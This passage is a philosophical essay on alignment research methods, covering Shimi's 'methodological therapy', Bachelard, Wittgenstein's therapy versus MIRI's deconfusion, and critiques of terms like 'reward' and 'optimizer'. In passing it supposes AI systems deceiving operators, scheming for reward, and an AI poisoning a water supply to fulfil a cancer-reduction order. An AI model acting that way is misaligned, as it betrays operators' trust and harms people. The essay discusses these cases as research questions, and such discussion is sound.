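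Shimi suspected that researchers could sometimes skip these things instead of finding ways to do them faster, and gave a historical case for each. Einstein arrived at relativity without new experiments, by reasoning from known laws of physics. Faraday, whom Soares had also used as an example, found the main principles of electromagnetism without formalizing them. The International Temperature Scale gave thermometers a common standard without a unified account, by fitting together fourteen scales and ranges with fifteenth-degree polynomials. Computer scientists gathered evidence without a proof that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find) by tracing how the question connects to many others.

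Researchers may keep doing something harmful and avoidable because of what Shimi calls a cached methodology. A method starts as an explicit idea about how to proceed in some situation. When it works, people stop thinking of it as an idea and start to see it as part of the world. They then keep using it where it no longer fits, unless it fails spectacularly. For example, someone who has learned that experiments exist to refute hypotheses may never think of running one just to explore. On a larger scale, Shimi says that almost every science that took shape after the early successes of physics copied the methods of physics into areas where they did not work.

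Methodological therapy consists of bringing such habits to light and then, together with the researcher, extending or replacing them. Six questions guide it:

1. What is the researcher trying to accomplish?
2. What cached methodologies is she following?
3. How did scientists and inventors in the past achieve similar aims?
4. What methods have people used through history, what did these allow them to do, and where did they fail?
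5. What purpose does the cached methodology serve?
6. What harm might come from exposing or replacing it?

Suppose a researcher has spent a year trying to prove that a certain kind of AI system will never deceive its operators. For now, she may only need to know whether the claim is likely enough to build on. If so, she could do what computer scientists have done with P ≠ NP and check what else would have to be true if the claim were. But a proof would also cover cases that nobody thought to check, so she may be right to keep trying if people are going to rely on the system.

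Shimi insists on talking with researchers, because models of science made without them may have little to do with their problems. The team also has to study history, since a therapist who only listens is not much use. He expected that answering even one or two of the questions would help, which mattered to him because he thought there might be only five to fifteen years to speed up alignment research.

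### Bachelard's psychoanalysis of science

Shimi credits the therapy metaphor to Gaston Bachelard, a French philosopher of science. Wittgenstein also compared his method with psychoanalysis, but Shimi does not mention him.

Bachelard set out the idea in *La formation de l'esprit scientifique* (1938), subtitled "a contribution to a psychoanalysis of objective knowledge". He argues there that we should think about scientific knowledge in terms of obstacles that arise within the act of knowing, rather than external ones such as the complexity of nature or the weakness of our senses. These "epistemological obstacles" usually arise because something people already believe stops them from learning more. One chapter is about a "verbal obstacle", the sponge, a familiar image that people applied too broadly. Others deal with the tendency to explain things by hidden substances, or to see life in everything.

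Because the obstacle is supposed knowledge, more observations will not remove it. Scientists have to break with it, which Bachelard calls a rupture. Rheinberger (2021), in *A Remark on Gaston Bachelard's Idea of a Psychoanalysis of Knowledge*, explains that the main rupture is between everyday experience and science, but that others follow as scientists discover errors in what they had learned. Bachelard uses "psychoanalysis" to mean exposing the hidden obstacle so that scientists can move on.

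Bachelard borrowed very loosely from psychoanalysis. He mentions Freud only once in the book, in passing, and Maryse Choisy, whom Freud had analysed, said that Bachelard understood nothing of psychoanalysis. Rheinberger argues that Bachelard was studying a culture's way of thinking over generations, not individual minds. His evidence came mostly from seventeenth- and eighteenth-century books on natural philosophy.

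Shimi therefore changed Bachelard's idea. Bachelard applied it to dead authors and their culture, while Shimi wanted to sit down with living researchers, as a therapist would. He also narrowed what the therapy treats, from obstacles that include images, words and beliefs about nature to beliefs about how to do research.

Some of Shimi's own examples go beyond this limit. He says that Einstein had to uncover hidden assumptions about simultaneity, and that Faraday and Maxwell had to give up the assumption that bodies act on one another at a distance. Both are assumptions about the physical world. He adds that these physicists worked in unusual ways, but a new method alone did not get them past the obstacle. The history therefore supports Bachelard's broad claim better than it supports a therapy for methods in particular.

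### Objections and the planned trial

The interviews cannot show that the therapy works. They covered a handful of people, some of them Shimi's colleagues, and established only which activities these people find burdensome, though those activities may still be the best ones available.

A commenter on the proposal, a former physicist, objected that every historical case still used at least one of the four activities, as when Faraday relied on experiments. Physicists also divide the labour, so Einstein could skip new experiments because others had done the earlier ones. Shimi answered that he had not meant to dismiss the activities, but that a useful activity easily turns into one that people think they must *always* perform. The commenter accepted this but had thought it was obvious, and asked why smart, curious people would follow methods they had not examined.

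As a doctoral student in physics, the commenter used a supervisor's methods to get started quickly, then had too little time to examine the assumptions behind them because of the pressure to publish. This is a cached methodology in Shimi's sense, but the student knew about it and kept it because of the incentives. The student would therefore have learned nothing new from therapy that exposes hidden habits.

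Another commenter pointed out that a researcher's other habits have adapted to her present method, so replacing it will usually make something worse, at least for a while. The commenter suggested that it might be safer to experiment on newcomers, who have less to lose. Shimi replied that replacement would come late, after the therapist had made the researcher aware of the habit and shown her some alternatives. He preferred established researchers because their past work could be used to judge whether the therapy had helped. That would have been a reasonable test, but neither he nor Conjecture seems to have published one.

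Shimi had planned a trial with Conjecture's interpretability team, which studied the inner workings of neural networks, and with participants in the Refine incubator. Two months later, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he scored the incubator zero out of five on its goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas of their own. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme, and he thought they had come to understand the alignment problem deeply. He describes the teaching as mostly discussion of two of his other ideas and feedback on the participants' own, and does not mention methodological therapy. Conjecture planned no further cohorts, and Shimi meant to concentrate on epistemology.

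In a review of its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) reported that its teams, including the interpretability team, had moved from long, deep projects to short cycles of trying something and adjusting. It said the interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. Those two months began at about the time of Shimi's proposal, but the company presents the change as a response to its own slow progress and does not credit the therapy. It judged that the epistemology team's work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it".

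Shimi does not seem to have returned to the therapy, though he went on writing about methods. In *A Methodologist's Apology*, an essay on his blog *For Methods*, he asks why physicists so often fail at problems in medicine, social science or alignment, where he thinks there has been next to no progress in ten years. He draws on the philosopher Mark Wilson, who argues that most problems would require far more calculation than people can manage, so we solve them by finding shortcuts. A shortcut works only where it can rely on some regularity in the world. For example, cooks can guess at quantities because most dishes turn out well over a wide range of proportions, but bakers have to weigh their flour.

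Shimi uses the history of scurvy to show the danger of not knowing why a method works. The British navy prevented the disease with lemon juice but did not know about vitamin C. It later switched to limes, and scurvy returned. The navy's mistake would fit both his 1938 source and his 2022 proposal, because people carried a trusted practice into conditions where it failed. But his new remedy is to find out what the practice depends on, which a researcher can do without a therapist.

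## Is deconfusion a form of Wittgenstein's therapy?

In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares illustrates deconfusion with a puzzle about infinity that he couldn't solve when he was ten. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when we subtract infinity from both sides? The puzzle is a good test of whether deconfusion resembles Wittgenstein's therapy, because Wittgenstein wrote at length about the theory that resolves it and distrusted much of what people said about that theory.

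### Subtracting infinity

The child's equation is 8 + ∞ = ∞. Subtracting ∞ from both sides gives 8 = 0, which is false, though each step looks like ordinary arithmetic.

Georg Cantor, the German mathematician who founded set theory in the late nineteenth century, gave the definition needed to find the mistake. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with nothing left over on either side. If we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 0 to 7, and each old number n with n + 8. Everything then has exactly one partner, so adding the eight objects has not changed the size of the set, and in this sense 8 plus infinity is infinity.

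Subtraction is different. If someone takes five apples from a bowl of twelve, seven remain, whichever five they took. With the whole numbers, how many remain depends on which ones we remove. Removing all of them leaves none, removing 8 and every later number leaves the eight numbers from 0 to 7, and removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many odd ones. Yet the three removed sets have the same size, since we can pair each whole number n with n + 8 or with 2n. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single answer, and the child went wrong by assuming that it had one.

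This closely resembles Wittgenstein's treatment of Augustine, who took a requirement from measuring with a ruler and applied it to time. The child likewise takes a rule from finite numbers and uses it where it doesn't hold. In both cases, the question goes away without the answer the questioner wanted.

But the cure for the child's puzzle goes beyond reminders. We have two tests for whether one collection has as many members as another. We can pair the members off, or rely on the principle that a whole has more members than any of its parts. The tests always agree for finite collections. They conflict for the even numbers, which pair off with all the whole numbers but are only some of them. A follower of Wittgenstein could point this out to the child and stop there. Cantor chose the pairing test, although nothing in the everyday use of "as many" required it, and built an arithmetic on it.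 His definition is closer to what Carnap called explication.

### Wittgenstein on Cantor's paradise

David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, said that no one would drive mathematicians from the paradise Cantor had created for them. Moore, in *The Infinite*, pairs this with Wittgenstein's reply in his 1939 Cambridge lectures. Wittgenstein said he wouldn't dream of driving anyone out. He would try to show them that it was not a paradise, so that they would leave of their own accord: "You're welcome to this; just look about you."

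His main target was Cantor's diagonal argument, which mathematicians take to show that some infinite sets are bigger than others. Suppose someone lists numbers between 0 and 1 as endless decimals, beginning 0.3333…, 0.1415…, 0.4142… and 0.5000…. The first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on, are 3, 4, 4, 0 and so forth. Replacing each 4 with a 3, and every other digit with a 4, gives 0.4334…. This number differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second in its second, and so on, so it is not on the list. The same method works on any list, so nobody can pair off the whole numbers with all the decimals. Mathematicians conclude that there are more decimals than whole numbers.

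In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a collection drawn from his manuscripts, Wittgenstein imagines someone presenting this as proof that a certain ordering "can't be done". He replies that he doesn't know what it is that can't be done. He thought the argument brings out a difference in kind between two concepts of number, which people then misdescribe as a difference in size. In *Wittgenstein’s Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge 1939*, he suggests that the argument appeals to people because of the whirl they feel when someone shows them numbers bigger than the infinite.

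Wittgenstein traced the confusion to a picture of the infinite as something enormously big. *Leaving Mathematics As It Is* (Dawson, 2015) quotes a remark that "and so on" abbreviates a list someone could finish when it follows "A, B, C, D", but after "1, 2, 3, 4" it abbreviates nothing and only tells us that we may keep going. Big Think's *Turing and Wittgenstein* recounts how Wittgenstein teased the mathematician Alan Turing, who attended his lectures, by asking how many numerals he had learned to write. Turing said cautiously that anywhere else he would answer "countably infinite", and Wittgenstein marvelled that he had learned so many in so short a time. In Wittgenstein's view, Turing had learned a technique with no end.

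Interpreters disagree about how much of set theory survives this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics*, Victor Rodych argues that Wittgenstein rejected set theory. Around 1930 Wittgenstein called it "utter nonsense" and denied that the rule m = 2n pairs all the numbers with some of them. In his view, the rule yields (2,1), (4,2), (6,3) and as many more pairs as anyone wants, but never a finished pairing of two infinite collections. According to Rodych, he kept this view and later added that signs belong to mathematics only if people also use them outside it. He thought set theory had no such use, so he regarded it as only a game with signs, at least for the time being. If Rodych is right, Wittgenstein rejected the pairing that clears up Soares's puzzle.

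This is hard to reconcile with §124 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein says that philosophy "leaves mathematics as it is". Moore has used the same remark against him. Set theorists accept the result that some infinite sets are bigger than others, and Wittgenstein seems to want them to stop using the word "bigger". Bold answers in *From Pictures to Employments* that Wittgenstein objects to neither the word nor the result, only to what the word leads people to imagine, such as a realm of unimaginably vast objects. Bold thinks that asking whether the infinite is real is as confused as asking whether the average person is real. Against Rodych, he cites the 1939 lectures, where Wittgenstein says that finitists, who deny that there are infinite sets, are as confused as their opponents. Both sides focus on a form of words and forget to ask how people use it.

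Dawson defends a similar reading by separating the calculations from what Wittgenstein called "prose", the words mathematicians put around them. Anyone can tell by counting that five things are more than four. Comparing the decimals with the whole numbers took a new kind of argument, and calling one collection "bigger" in both cases hides that difference. Wittgenstein wrote that even the calculus of set theory was not incorrect and was "at worst uninteresting".

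Bold and Dawson's reading is better because it is consistent with both §124 and Wittgenstein's explicit criticism of finitism, but it makes him sound milder than he was. He told his class that set theory was invented because of misunderstandings and had no other use. He badly underrated the theory, which mathematicians use as a common language for most of their subject.

On this milder reading, Soares's example still works, because anyone can apply the rules "add eight" and "double it" without imagining an infinite heap. But Wittgenstein would not accept that learning Cantor's theory is enough, since a student can master the proofs and still think of infinity as a huge amount. Soares might well agree that this student remains confused.

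### Building, explaining and reforming

Section 124 also says that no mathematical discovery can advance philosophy. For Wittgenstein, a "leading problem of mathematical logic" is a mathematical problem like any other. By that standard, logical induction cannot relieve anyone's puzzlement about the word "probably", even if it is excellent mathematics. Soares, by contrast, valued it because it clarified how we reason.

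Deconfusion seems a little closer to Wittgenstein's therapy in light of how he treated Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic. Dawson points out that Wittgenstein accepted Russell's system as a new calculus with real similarities to arithmetic, and objected only to the claim that it gave arithmetic a foundation. Wittgenstein could have treated logical induction the same way, comparing its market prices with a mathematician's use of "probably" to see where the two are alike. He would have objected to the claim that the prices were what mathematicians had meant all along, but Soares doesn't make that claim and calls the theory a hint about why we use the word.

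Paulson (2023), a critic from mathematics, thinks Wittgenstein's philosophy leaves out this sort of work. In *Wittgenstein on natural science, mathematics and logic*, he draws on his experience of writing computer-checkable proofs to object that Wittgenstein reduces mathematics to calculation, when somebody first has to decide what to prove things about. Évariste Galois, for example, did not use calculation to arrive at the concept of a group, which is now used throughout algebra. The charge is partly unfair, because Wittgenstein insisted that mathematicians are inventors. But he was interested in how concepts mislead us once we have them, whereas Soares needs to know how to find better ones.

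Yudkowsky's way of dissolving a question also differs from Wittgenstein's because it looks for the mental mechanism that makes the question feel real. Wittgenstein rules out explanations of that kind in §109. A hypothesis about the brain may turn out to be false, while Wittgenstein's reminders need only the speaker's agreement. Some philosophers have tried to combine the two approaches. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Wittgenstein and Naturalism*, Eugen Fischer uses research on how people process language to support Wittgenstein's idea that an "urge to misunderstand" produces merely apparent problems. Psychology then explains why people fall for an analogy, but the treatment can still be to show them the analogy, whereas for Yudkowsky the explanation is itself the treatment. Alignment researchers also need mechanisms because they have to predict what a trained system will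 do, which they can't do by surveying how people use the word "goal".

The two projects also end at different points. In §133 Wittgenstein says that the real discovery is the one that lets him stop doing philosophy when he wants to, and so gives philosophy peace. Suppose an engineer is troubled about what "optimization" is, and someone convinces her that the word has several uses and no hidden essence. That may give her peace, but if she still cannot tell whether the system she is training will pursue targets of its own, Soares's problem remains unsolved.

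In §132, Wittgenstein says that reforming our terminology to prevent misunderstandings in practice is "perfectly possible", but that he deals with a different kind of case. The confusions that concern him arise when language is like an engine idling, not when it is doing work. Much of deconfusion is the practical reform he set aside. The quantilizer, for instance, is a way for designers to limit how hard a system optimizes.

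Some deconfusion may still count as therapy in Wittgenstein's sense, though. When people argue over whether a future machine will *really* have goals, and cannot say what would count for or against it, the word "goal" may well be idling. The same could be true of Soares's question of why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a haunted forest represents the world and a chessboard does not. Applying §132 to deconfusion therefore means asking, of each question, whether any work depends on the answer.

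In 1939, Turing argued that a hidden contradiction in a system of calculation could do practical harm, because clerks could follow the system faithfully and the bridge they designed might still fall down. Wittgenstein replied that bridges fall because someone has used a wrong natural law or made a mistake in calculating. Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, defends Wittgenstein by arguing that if the rules forbid drawing conclusions from a contradiction, a clerk who draws one has miscalculated. But this protects only engineers who have adopted such rules beforehand. The philosopher Charles Chihara sided with Turing, because clerks can also follow bad rules correctly. Soares's worry about building AI with imprecise concepts is much the same, since the fault may show only after people have relied on what they built.

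Turing later attempted a reform of the kind that §132 allows. In a 1944–45 note on mathematical notation, he proposed going through current books on mathematics, physics and engineering, listing the notations in common use and examining "what they really mean". He said that Wittgenstein's lectures had suggested one of the principles in the note, but that Wittgenstein was not to blame for its shortcomings.

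### "Reward", "agent" and "optimizer"

The alignment work closest to therapy is a warning about names. It goes back to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls the main loop "understand" has assumed what he ought to show, and is likely to fool himself first. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood something. He also criticized Conniver, a programming language he had helped to design, for calling its multiple databases "contexts", as if the name made it easy to understand a sentence in context.

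Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, quotes McDermott at length and applies the warning to alignment researchers. His clearest example is "reward". In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a system does, and the training procedure uses the score to adjust the system so that some kinds of behaviour become more likely. Because people call the score a reward, and a reward is something one wants, it seems obvious that the system wants a high score and will scheme to get one. That conclusion no longer seems to follow if "reward" is replaced with "the number that determines the adjustment". Turner says the same about "agent", a name people give to a system largely because they trained it by reinforcement learning, and about "optimizer", which can suggest an intention where there is only a procedure.

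The technique resembles one in §90, where Wittgenstein says that one can remove some misunderstandings by substituting one form of expression for another. Like Wittgenstein, Turner also leaves the words in use. He grants that some are useful and that researchers need some to communicate, but he asks people to use better ones at least in their private thoughts.

Renaming removes a bad argument, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. A system trained with "the number that determines the adjustment" might still end up pursuing that number. Demski's Breaker raised this possibility, and researchers have to study machines to find out whether it happens.

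Turner also criticizes deconfusion itself. He finds it odd when people say they worry about "goal-directed optimizers", aren't sure what those are, and so plan to work on deconfusion. One may have the very Wittgensteinian suspicion that the phrase produced the worry, in which case the researcher is trying to find a meaning for words that frightened her.

The best answer to it is in tsvibt's *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), which was not written as a reply to him. The essay argues that any hopeful approach to alignment has to begin with vague ideas in common language, because nobody has adequate concepts yet. A researcher can keep using a vague idea as it is, replace it with a clear definition that captures only part of it, or discard it. Discarding it loses nothing if the idea was hopeless, as with a plan to build an AI that never feels anger. But she may still need an idea she has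 discarded. For example, she may give up the word "wanting" because no definition of it works. If her system still chooses actions for their consequences, something must determine which consequences it pursues, and she will need a word for that. She is then likely to bring back the old concept under another name, with its confusions intact.

People have often had good reason to worry before they could say clearly what worried them. Sailors feared scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins, but they could point to men with bleeding gums. A worry about goal-directed optimizers needs evidence too, and Soares can point to human beings, whose aims differ from what evolution selected for. That justifies starting with a vague worry, but not leaving it vague. Turner's test is still fair. If the worry disappears when someone restates it without the suggestive words, it probably rested on those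 words alone.

### Alignment work that cites Wittgenstein

Some writers on alignment do draw on Wittgenstein by name. They use his account of rules and language, however, and not his therapy.

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, start from Wittgenstein's point that a rule does not settle how people are to apply it. A powerful AI told to reduce the number of people with cancer might poison the water supply, since dead people do not have cancer, and this would fit the order as well as finding a cure would. Instructions between people have the same problem, but according to the paper, people usually overcome it because they have had similar training and live in communities that use the rules in similar ways. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya therefore want developers to control for such psychological, social and cultural factors when they assemble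 training data and write fixed restrictions. They think more precise code is important but can never solve the problem by itself.

They follow Wittgenstein in looking at what a system does rather than asking whether it has the right thoughts or values inside. But they build a general model from his remarks and derive techniques from it, whereas he wanted to remove particular puzzles. They also rely heavily on training, and even say that for Wittgenstein 3 + 3 = 6 because of it. Matthíasson notes, however, that in the 1939 lectures Wittgenstein called it absurd to say that we invent the result of a multiplication. We learn the rules and then find out the result.

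Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya describe their paper as the first to connect Wittgenstein with AI safety, though a LessWrong post had connected them the year before. The language model GPT-4 wrote that post, *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023), as an experiment, with feedback from Chris Leong. John Wentworth's hypothesis is that different minds, including artificial ones, will tend to arrive at the same basic concepts because of how the world is structured. If so, people could more easily find their own concepts inside a machine. The post objects that words get their meaning from "language games", the activities in which people use them, and that these vary between cultures and change over time.

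Wentworth replied that his hypothesis is about concepts, not words, and that one word can stand for different concepts in different settings. This seems right, since people can use "family" in many ways and still share a concept of a parent. Another commenter raised the better objection that the concepts a mind forms depend on what it finds useful, so minds with different purposes might divide up the world differently. The same commenter still expected some convergence, because most things that persist have to cope with the same reality. GPT-4's answer to Wentworth was weaker. Wentworth had criticised the later Wittgenstein for caring too much about language, and GPT-4 defended Wittgenstein with the closing sentence of the *Tractatus*, whose approach the later Wittgenstein had given up.
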